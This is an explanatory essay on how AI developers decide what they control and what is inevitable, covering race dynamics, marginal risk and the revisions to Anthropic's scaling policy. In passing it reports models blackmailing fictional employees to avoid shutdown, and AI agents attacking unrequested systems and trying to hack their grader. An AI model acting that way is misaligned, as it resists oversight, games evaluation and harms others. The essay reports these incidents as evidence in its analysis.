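# How AI developers decide what they control and what is inevitable

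## What it means to treat something as inevitable

Companies that build the most capable AI systems often justify the work by saying that others would build the same systems anyway. In doing so, they separate what they can choose, such as when to release a model and how carefully to test it, from what they take as given, such as what rivals will do, how much computing power exists, and what governments will require. Much of the disagreement over how fast to build AI is about which things belong in each group.

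Whether a company treats a rival's release as inevitable can change its decision about releasing its own model, even when the model, the test results and the possible harm are the same. For example, a company's tests might suggest that its new model would help an ordinary criminal break into hospital networks. Adequate safeguards need three more months of work, and the company believes that a rival will release an equally capable model, with no better safeguards, in one month. If the rival will release on that date whatever the company does, waiting delays the danger by only one month, and for the other two the company loses customers while criminals use the rival's model. If the rival would also wait once it saw the company waiting, the delay keeps the danger away for all three months.

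In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (roughly, how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

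### The developers and their safety frameworks

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. There is no agreed list of frontier developers, and *marginal risk is bs*, an opinion piece on LessWrong, puts the number at three to ten, depending on how one counts.

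Most of these companies have a *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Typically the developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to having certain protections in place once a model has it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 (Williams and Freund, 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Several frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor lacks similar ones, so the assumption about the rival also appears in written company policy.

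### Three meanings of "we can't change that"

A *fixed factor* is anything a decision-maker takes as given when choosing, whether or not it could be changed. An engineer designing a bridge treats gravity as a fixed factor, and usually the budget too, although the client could raise the budget. Nobody can design anything while treating every quantity as open, so taking the budget as given is often sensible. It is a mistake only if the bridge needed more money and the engineer could have asked for it.

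How much "we" can control in AI depends heavily on who "we" are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, but that "we" can affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. The extent of that influence, he wrote, "depends on how we define 'we'". An essay in Time observes that when people worry that someone less responsible will sprint ahead if "we" don't, the word usually means researchers in the West, but sometimes a single laboratory or company. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was referring to a country when he said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

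Calling something inevitable can mean that it is beyond one company's control, beyond the control of all the companies acting together, or beyond anyone's control in the time available. A rival's release date, say the first of March, could be inevitable in any of these senses.

**Beyond one company's control.** The company with the risky model lacks *unilateral control* over the rival's release date, where unilateral control is the power of one developer to change an outcome by its own choice. It may still have some influence, since an early release could make the rival hurry and a visible delay could make it relax, but it can't count on either effect. The rival likewise can't change the first company's date by its own choice. But the two companies could agree to wait until June. That would be an exercise of *collective control*, the power of several parties to change together what none can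 change alone. Both companies would therefore be wrong to conclude that the dates can't move just because neither can move the other's date alone.

**Beyond the companies' joint control.** Suppose both companies want to wait, but competition law forbids them to agree on release dates. Or suppose the rival is a state laboratory that takes orders from a ministry and has no interest in bargaining with companies. In either case, the companies can't change the date even if they all want to, but governments still can. A legislature could permit the agreement or order everyone to wait, or two governments could make a deal.

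Some factors are **beyond anyone's control in the time available**. Suppose the rival brings its release date forward and puts the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the internet this morning, and thousands of people have copied them by noon. No law will get them back. In a less final case, the release is due on Friday, but the fastest possible law would take months. A year earlier, lawmakers could have changed the date, and perhaps two chief executives could have done so by phone. The description should include the time limit because a factor that several parties could once have changed can become fixed while they treat it as fixed.

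People often confuse claims about whether humanity, one company, or a bloc of companies and their governments could prevent powerful AI. Amodei made all three kinds of claim in one paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. Any of these claims could be true while another is false, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

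Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed a plan whose steps he sorted by who has to act. A company can take one step alone, which is to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries must take another together, partly with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. A third needs agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. These divisions are roughly the same as in the release-date example, except that the plan leaves out things nobody can do, since they can't be steps in a plan.

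### When each company's caution depends on the others

Even if the companies could jointly move the date and would all like to, it might stay where it is. The usual explanation is a *collective action problem*, in which each party does worse by holding back alone, though all would do better if all held back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, gave the standard account for AI. Safety work takes time and money. If being first brings a large enough reward, a company that cuts its safety work improves its place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Once they all have, their order is much the same as before, but their systems are riskier.

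The definition used by Askell and her co-authors bears on the question of fixed factors because it makes a company's choice depend on what it expects its rivals to do. In an older version, which they take from the social theorist Jon Elster, each party gains by refusing to cooperate *regardless* of what the others do. They replace this with a weaker condition, that each party gains by refusing *given what it expects* the others to do. Under the older version, a company has no need to predict its rivals, because it gains by racing whatever they do. Under the weaker one, a company that confidently expected the others to hold back might do better by holding back too.

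Companies that "cooperate" in this sense maintain an acceptable level of safety work, but they can still compete over everything else. A collective action problem isn't always bad for the public. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies fighting it, but their customers get lower prices. The public suffers when the harm also falls on outsiders, as it does with pollution.

AI development may not have this structure. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people can be building AI very fast without that being the best selfish move for each of them. They may have misread their own interests. If so, a rival that looks certain to keep racing could stop once it understood its position better, without a treaty or any sacrifice.

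### Three claims about what will happen anyway

Developers and their critics usually argue about advanced AI as a whole, which is a broader question than the release date. Here too, they use "inevitable" for several different claims, so it helps to name each one.

- *The arrival claim*: someone will build advanced AI at some point.
- *The timing claim*: someone will build it about as soon without us.
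- *The safety claim*: it will be no safer if we abstain.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives a careful version of the arrival claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is conditional and gives no date. Bostrom adds that even if something like it is true, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. *Differential technological development*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the book at length.

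It is easy to see that the timing claim does not follow. Suppose that advanced AI is certain to arrive, that it arrives in 2030 if a given company takes part, and that it arrives in 2033 if the company stays out. The arrival claim is then true and the timing claim is wrong by three years. (A patient will certainly die at some point, and nobody infers that treatment makes no difference to when.)

The safety claim doesn't follow either. Suppose this time that advanced AI will arrive in 2030 whatever the company does. Without the company in the field, the remaining developers might feel less pressure and test their systems for longer, in which case abstaining would have made AI safer. Or the field might have lost the one developer whose safety methods the others copied, in which case abstaining would have made AI more dangerous. The safety claim follows only if the danger of advanced AI would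 be the same whoever built it and however they went about it. Amodei rejects that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to.

Someone can also reject the timing claim but accept the safety claim. A company's absence might delay AI by three years, but the world would be no safer if nobody used the extra time. Amodei had this sort of worry about early calls for a pause. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so extra time then would have helped little.

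Developers often assert that if they held back, a more reckless developer would take the lead and AI would be *less* safe. This is easy to confuse with the weaker safety claim, that holding back would make AI no safer. If true, the weaker claim shows only that a company does no extra harm by building, while the stronger one gives it a positive reason to build.

Bostrom describes a technology that brings a small benefit B to whoever develops it and a larger total harm H to everybody. Even a largely altruistic person might develop it, reasoning that H will come anyway and that they might as well have B. This reasoning works only if H would be about as large and come about as soon without them. The claim that H will come doesn't establish this, because without them H might come in thirty years instead of next year, or be much smaller.

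### Replaceability and marginal risk

The timing and safety claims depend on the idea of *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job, many of those patients would have lived anyway, so the first surgeon made less difference than a hundred lives saved. 80,000 Hours came to put less weight on the argument, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when a candidate turns it down.

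The claim that a frontier developer is replaceable can be about timing or safety. The timing claim is that others would reach the same capabilities about as soon. The safety claim is that they would take as much care. A company could be easy to replace in one respect and hard to replace in the other. Each developer could also be replaceable on its own even if all of them together are not, just as a hospital might manage well without any one of its surgeons but not if it lost them all.

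The same gap between one developer and all developers appears in how risk is measured. *Absolute risk* is the whole risk that a developer's systems pose. *Marginal risk* is the risk they add to what other developers' systems already pose. Williams, Dreksler and their co-authors explain that marginal risk is used more widely to mean a difference from some baseline, which could also be human performance, the developer's own previous model or the state of the world at an earlier date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A model that adds a lot of risk to the world of 2023 may add very little to a world where a similar model is already on sale.

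A developer's absolute and marginal risk can differ widely. If three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2 per cent. Without one of the developers, it falls to 96 per cent, so that developer's absolute risk is 80 per cent and its marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points. All three can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 points, even though the risk from this source would be zero if all three stopped. If each has a 10 per cent chance instead, the total is 27.1 per cent and each developer's marginal risk is 8.1 points, close to its absolute risk. Both calculations assume that the other two developers' risks stay constant when the third leaves. Whether they would is the same question as the earlier one about the rival's release date.

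## The case for building AI because others will

A developer that adds almost nothing to the total risk has an excuse for building AI but still needs a reason. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought they had one. They believed that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, so people who worried about its dangers should be among the builders, where they could work more carefully than the others and perhaps make the others more careful too. Proponents have changed this *participation argument* a good deal since Sam Altman put a version of it in a short email in 2015.

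### From Google's rival to OpenAI's rival

On 25 May 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could keep humanity from building AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the researchers would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied the same night that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces it.

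Altman's email moves from a claim about humanity to a decision for one group. Even if nobody can stop humanity from building AI, a second laboratory might make it arrive sooner, and Altman didn't discuss that. He wanted to join in because of who would otherwise be first. Musk gave a similar account in court in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" (someone who unfairly favours his own species).

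Altman thought AI would inevitably be developed, but he treated releasing it as a choice. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI's 2018 charter gave a fuller version of the argument for taking part. It said the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what happened with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can), because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise fits the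 argument, because a careful leader removes the main reason for another laboratory to compete.

The founders soon disagreed about who was careful enough. In September 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one, but they also feared that the company structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator himself.

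At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted how powerful AI would become, but that his group didn't think the leaders were taking seriously the need to build it well. Anthropic started as the careful alternative to OpenAI, which had itself started as the careful alternative to Google.

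Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a research motive, saying that a major reason the company exists is to study safety on the most capable models. Its researchers expected the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level. Some of their safety methods worked only on large models, and they needed to see how methods behaved as models grew. They also thought that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on such models could produce convincing evidence of it. The company treated the speed of the field as fixed. It said it might prefer a slower transition, lasting centuries rather than decades, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected and "not the ones we hope for".

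### The argument in five premises

The following argument combines points from these sources and Amodei's 2026 essays. In it, "we" means a developer that thinks it is careful.

1. Powerful AI is coming.
2. Our absence would not delay it much.
3. Developers differ in how much care they take, and we take more than most.
4. Being at the frontier lets us do better safety research, influence our rivals and have a voice in policy.
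5. These gains outweigh the harm we do by speeding up the field.

Amodei concluded in November 2026 that AI can be less dangerous overall with a cautious company in the field than without one. This is true only if other developers would build similarly powerful AI without that company but would be unlikely to supply the same caution.

**Powerful AI is coming.** By "powerful AI" Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He expects it because of the *scaling laws*, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training data. In 2025 he was 70 or 80 per cent confident and allowed that progress might stop within months. Progress instead sped up, and by September 2026 he was writing that it had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly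 because AI was helping to build its own successors. An unforeseen technical obstacle could still make the premise false, but that is much less likely than it seemed a few years ago. A worldwide ban that governments enforced could also make it false, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether countries can act together to stop powerful AI from being built.

**Our absence would not delay it much.** Amodei supports this mainly by arguing that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. But a simple formula can still be expensive to use. In the 2025 interview he said that until DeepSeek joined them, only three to five companies, all American, could produce frontier models, and that the cost of training one was heading towards $10 billion. One company's absence makes little difference to the date only if the others have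 the money and the will to do the work it would have done.

The premise that others would build it anyway was probably false for Amodei's group in 2019 and 2020. They were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he couldn't overemphasise how unlikely the idea had seemed at the time. Members of the group also led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic describes as arguably the first modern large language model. If they had stayed out, others might have taken much longer to try the same thing. Every serious rival now knows the formula, so losing any one company would matter less. If the premise is true in 2026, the group's earlier work is part of the reason.

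**Developers differ in care.** Amodei's evidence includes some companies' negligence about the sexualisation of children in their current models, which makes him doubt that they would handle more advanced dangers well. This is decent evidence that developers differ in attitude, but the argument depends on whether their models differ in safety. Amodei reports that Claude, in a laboratory experiment, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and that models from all the other major developers often did the same. He also says the whole industry uses broadly similar training methods, which could fail in similar ways. If careful and careless companies produce models that fail in the same ways, it matters much less which of them is ahead.

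Altman thought Google shouldn't be first, Sutskever and Brockman worried about Musk, and Amodei's group worried about OpenAI's leaders. Any of them may have been right, but people who distrust the existing laboratories are the ones who start new ones, so a founder's confidence that their laboratory will be more careful is weak evidence that it will be.

**Being at the frontier brings advantages.** The research advantage is the easiest to defend. *The Checklist*, a post by an Anthropic safety researcher, says that the ability to do safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, which a developer could lose through, for example, a shortage of computing power, a failed training run or a missed breakthrough. The advantage would shrink if outsiders could do the same research without building the models. Some now can, to a degree, because Anthropic has begun giving outside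 evaluators access much like an employee's, but this still requires a developer to build the models and agree to let the evaluators in.

The record on policy is more mixed. Anthropic supported two state laws that passed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to be open about their safety practices. But Amodei admits that American policymakers have largely rejected the company's proposals for chip export controls and judicious regulation. A company's influence on policy also helps safety only if the company uses it for that purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Anthropic has used its preference for narrow, "surgical" rules against rules that were already narrow, including an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

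### How the race to the top is meant to work

The most distinctive part of Anthropic's case is the argument that it can influence its rivals. Amodei calls this a *race to the top*, in which competition pushes developers to match each other's safety practices. He stresses that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

A practice starts to spread when one company adopts it and shows that a business can survive with it. If the practice is a technical method, the company publishes it and others can use it free. If it is a policy, such as testing for certain dangers, the company becomes known for it, and some people choose to work there because of it. Amodei says that whenever candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies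 "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because no one directs it.

This works only if the companies want to hire the same people, and those people care about X and can tell which companies have it. Adopting X must also cost a rival less than losing those recruits would. Publishing a policy or starting a research team is fairly cheap, but holding back a profitable model for half a year is expensive, and losing a few recruits may not be enough to make a rival do it. The mechanism should therefore spread inexpensive practices more easily than costly ones.

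Anthropic's decision to delay its first Claude model was costly. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held the model back for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. This somewhat supports the premise that others will go ahead, at least over a period of months. It doesn't support the race-to-the-top argument, although rivals can't easily match a delay that few outsiders know about.

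The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own testimony, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that changed. His claim about safety frameworks is easier to check. Anthropic published the first one, and he said in 2025 that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". The order of events fits his account, but adoption was slower. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, about seventeen months after Anthropic.

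The order also doesn't establish the cause. Governments were asking for such policies over the same period, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish them. Anthropic's example may have given the governments something definite to ask for. It would then have mattered a great deal, but through political pressure as well as competition for staff. Anthropic seems to have helped spread the form of a safety framework. That doesn't show how much care the frameworks added, because a rival can copy the document without the safeguards.

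Amodei doesn't think the race to the top is sufficient. In January 2026 he wrote that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, that commercial pressure will keep growing, and that he saw legislation as the only solution.

### The price of leading

The last premise, that the gains outweigh the added speed, is the hardest to check. Amodei concedes there is a real tension, because a leading company can do more to pull others up in a race to the top, but its lead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years and made many mistakes, though he thinks its record supports the strategy.

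The premise that one developer's absence would not slow AI development is hard to reconcile with the claim that the developer can strongly influence its rivals. Rivals that watch a developer closely enough to copy its safety practices will also hurry to match its new capabilities. The more the developer influences them, the harder it is to believe that they would move just as fast without it.

In its early years, Anthropic tried to gain influence over AI development without speeding it up. According to Anthropic, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began offering it to customers only when it was less far ahead of the best public models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company's leaders gave early investors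 and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and not push the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as frontier systems.

A company in second place might give up some influence but also cause less acceleration. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. A test of the fifth premise should therefore compare Anthropic with a slightly slower Anthropic as well as with no Anthropic at all. If second place brings most of the influence with much less of the acceleration, the argument supports having a laboratory but gives little reason to lead.

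### Why Amodei rejects a pause but wants to slow down

The three essays of 2026 share most of their premises but differ over speed. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that AI was so valuable, economically and militarily, that he couldn't see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, and that there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He did think "a slight moderation" was possible. Democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines for making them, gain a few years' lead, and use part of it to build more carefully. Laws and industry standards would manage the race between the democracies' own companies. Mowshowitz read the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would.

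In September Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

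Both reasons concern danger, and neither shows that rivals had become easier to restrain. They make a slowdown more worth attempting. They might also make it more feasible, but only if other developers and governments conclude from the same events that racing is against their own interests.

Amodei proposed *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A *pause*, by contrast, is a halt to training or releasing more capable models. The two are more alike than they sound, since a rival that would overtake a company during a year's pause would also gain on one that moved at half speed. For Amodei, the difference that matters is the effect on the American lead over China. If American developers slow down together, they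 can use up some of that lead without losing all of it, whereas a long enough halt would lose it.

Amodei had a different objection to earlier calls for a pause. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei thinks the laboratories would have had little use for the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment to prepare for later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he describes current models as an almost endless gold mine of insight, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

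This argument is about when extra time is most useful, and it doesn't depend on what rivals would have done in 2023. It is persuasive for laboratory research, but less so for laws and international agreements, which can take years to negotiate whether or not anyone has a dangerous model to study. Amodei himself lists public deliberation among the things more time would allow. A pause in 2023 might have given politicians a start on that work, though without alarming models to respond to, they might also have done very little.

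In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first depends on what others do. The other two would count against a long pause even if every developer offered to join it, so his case for building AI doesn't rest on the participation argument alone.

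Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This in effect adds a limit on absolute risk to the participation argument, which is about marginal risk. Under that argument alone, a company should continue as long as it is safer than its rivals and does more good than harm by taking part, even if its own models are very dangerous.

By November, he was treating powerful AI as inevitable but thought its danger depended on people's decisions. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with set odds of disaster, and thinks the right decisions can make the risks very small. He also thinks developers and governments can slow the last stretch of AI development but can't stop it.

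### When one researcher makes the argument

Safety researchers face a smaller version of the same choice when a frontier developer offers them a job. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after about seven years to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

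Carlsmith is much more pessimistic than Amodei. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely. He doesn't believe that medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways". He adds that people can abuse this reasoning, for example when they really just want to be involved.

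Amodei thinks there are good reasons to build AI whether or not others do, so he relies less on this argument than Carlsmith does. Carlsmith thinks the case for building it fails if the others would stop, and he says that in a wiser and better-coordinated world no company would be allowed to do what Anthropic does. He supports a global halt, in the right form, to building superintelligence until people understand far better how to build it safely.

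He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. In his view, it helps worsen the race, but it can also study frontier models, publish evidence of danger, set good examples and support sensible rules. He feels worse about the present landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that this thought experiment can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing elsewhere, and he is less sure of the answer than he would like. He is also wary of hopes that depend on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

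Carlsmith argues that joining a company can be right even if the company does net harm. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, but someone whose own work counteracts the harm can still do good there. His case for taking the job also relies on his being hard to replace, since he thinks his background suits him especially well to this work. The case is weaker for a researcher if someone equally careful would otherwise take the job.

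One objection is that each company should act as it would want all of them to act, in which case all would stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's stopping would not make them stop. This reply depends on those developers meaning what they say. It also applies only to stopping alone, and is not a reason to refuse a general halt if one became possible.

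Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy and published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader's comment under the essay quotes his former colleague Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, as saying he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, Karnofsky would ask what a pause could accomplish. An announcement might lead to regulation or persuade other companies to stop, or people might laugh and carry on. On this view, a developer would estimate its rivals' response anew when deciding whether to pause.

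Employees who make that estimate usually own shares in the company. Another reader objected that someone evaluating Claude should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation favours stopping. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest, strongest for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly so he could donate money and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

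## How safety policies make restraint depend on competitors

A developer can also state in advance, in its safety framework, how its rivals' behaviour will affect its own. A *unilateral commitment* binds the developer whatever its competitors do. A *conditional commitment* binds it only if competitors meet some condition, such as having strong protections themselves. An *escape clause* lets the developer relax promised safeguards if competitors lack similar ones.

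Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has contained all three. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, and over that time has come to think that a developer should promise only what it can do alone and make the rest depend on what others do.

### From an emergency exception to a new default

In the 2023 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, which Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. A business rival with somewhat weaker safeguards would not have qualified. Even in an emergency, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

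The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy broadened the escape clause so that an ordinary competitor could trigger it. The clause applied if another developer had passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

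Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. If a model will become dangerous before the safeguards are ready, a company can keep that promise only by pausing.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if the careful developer had kept going.

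Anthropic describes its old policy as limiting its models' absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overstates the change, because the 2024 escape clause already took other developers into account. The bigger difference is that uncertainty about competitors used to favour waiting and now favours continuing. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a dangerous rival. Under version 3, it has no duty to delay its most capable models unless it has good evidence that its rivals are well behind or are careful themselves.

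Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats those words. So the company gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals. One argument for changing such a rule early is that a company that waits until a rival is overtaking it will rewrite the rule under pressure, and few people will trust its reasons. But by changing it early, Anthropic gave up whatever influence the promise had on rivals before it could learn how they would respond.

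Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's promise to hold back at about the time when the company's test results were becoming too uncertain for it to show that the promise didn't yet apply. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

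### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Version 3 is built around a table that lists dangerous capabilities, what Anthropic plans to do about each, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The four rows cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. Anthropic's main promises about competitors depend on the row about automated research.

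In version 3.4, a developer can reach this threshold if its models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It can also reach the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is worth nine times as much computing power. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings that much. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

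For this threshold, Anthropic says it will do five things:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for its models;
- test its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings and partly by trying to provoke bad behaviour;
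- become better at finding *jailbreaks* (ways round a model's safeguards) than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes combined;
- publish reports on the results, with review by at least one outside expert.

Its recommendation for the whole industry is that a developer should make a strong argument for each of these claims:

- no user, even one with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its models;
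- malicious insiders with the highest level of access gain no significant help either, which probably means restricting even the chief executive;
- the models have no dangerous goals from training, or are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

Anthropic's list for itself is mostly work to do, while the list for the industry is results to demonstrate. A developer could log everything, run every test and publish every report, and still find that its model was unsafe. It should then hold the model back under the industry recommendation, but under Anthropic's plan for itself, it would have finished the work and still have to decide what to do.

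The gap between the columns is smaller in other rows. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least the protections it calls *ASL-3*, which include access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and programs that screen for dangerous requests. It expects these protections to meet its standard for the industry continuously, though it won't guarantee that they will against attackers who keep adapting. Williams and Freund note that the company promises such protections whatever its competitors do.

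Anthropic has already done some of the work on automated research. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached a goal for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic had built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of reward programmes run between April and September. The goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but it shows that a company can set itself a difficult task and finish it early without needing to know what a competitor was doing.

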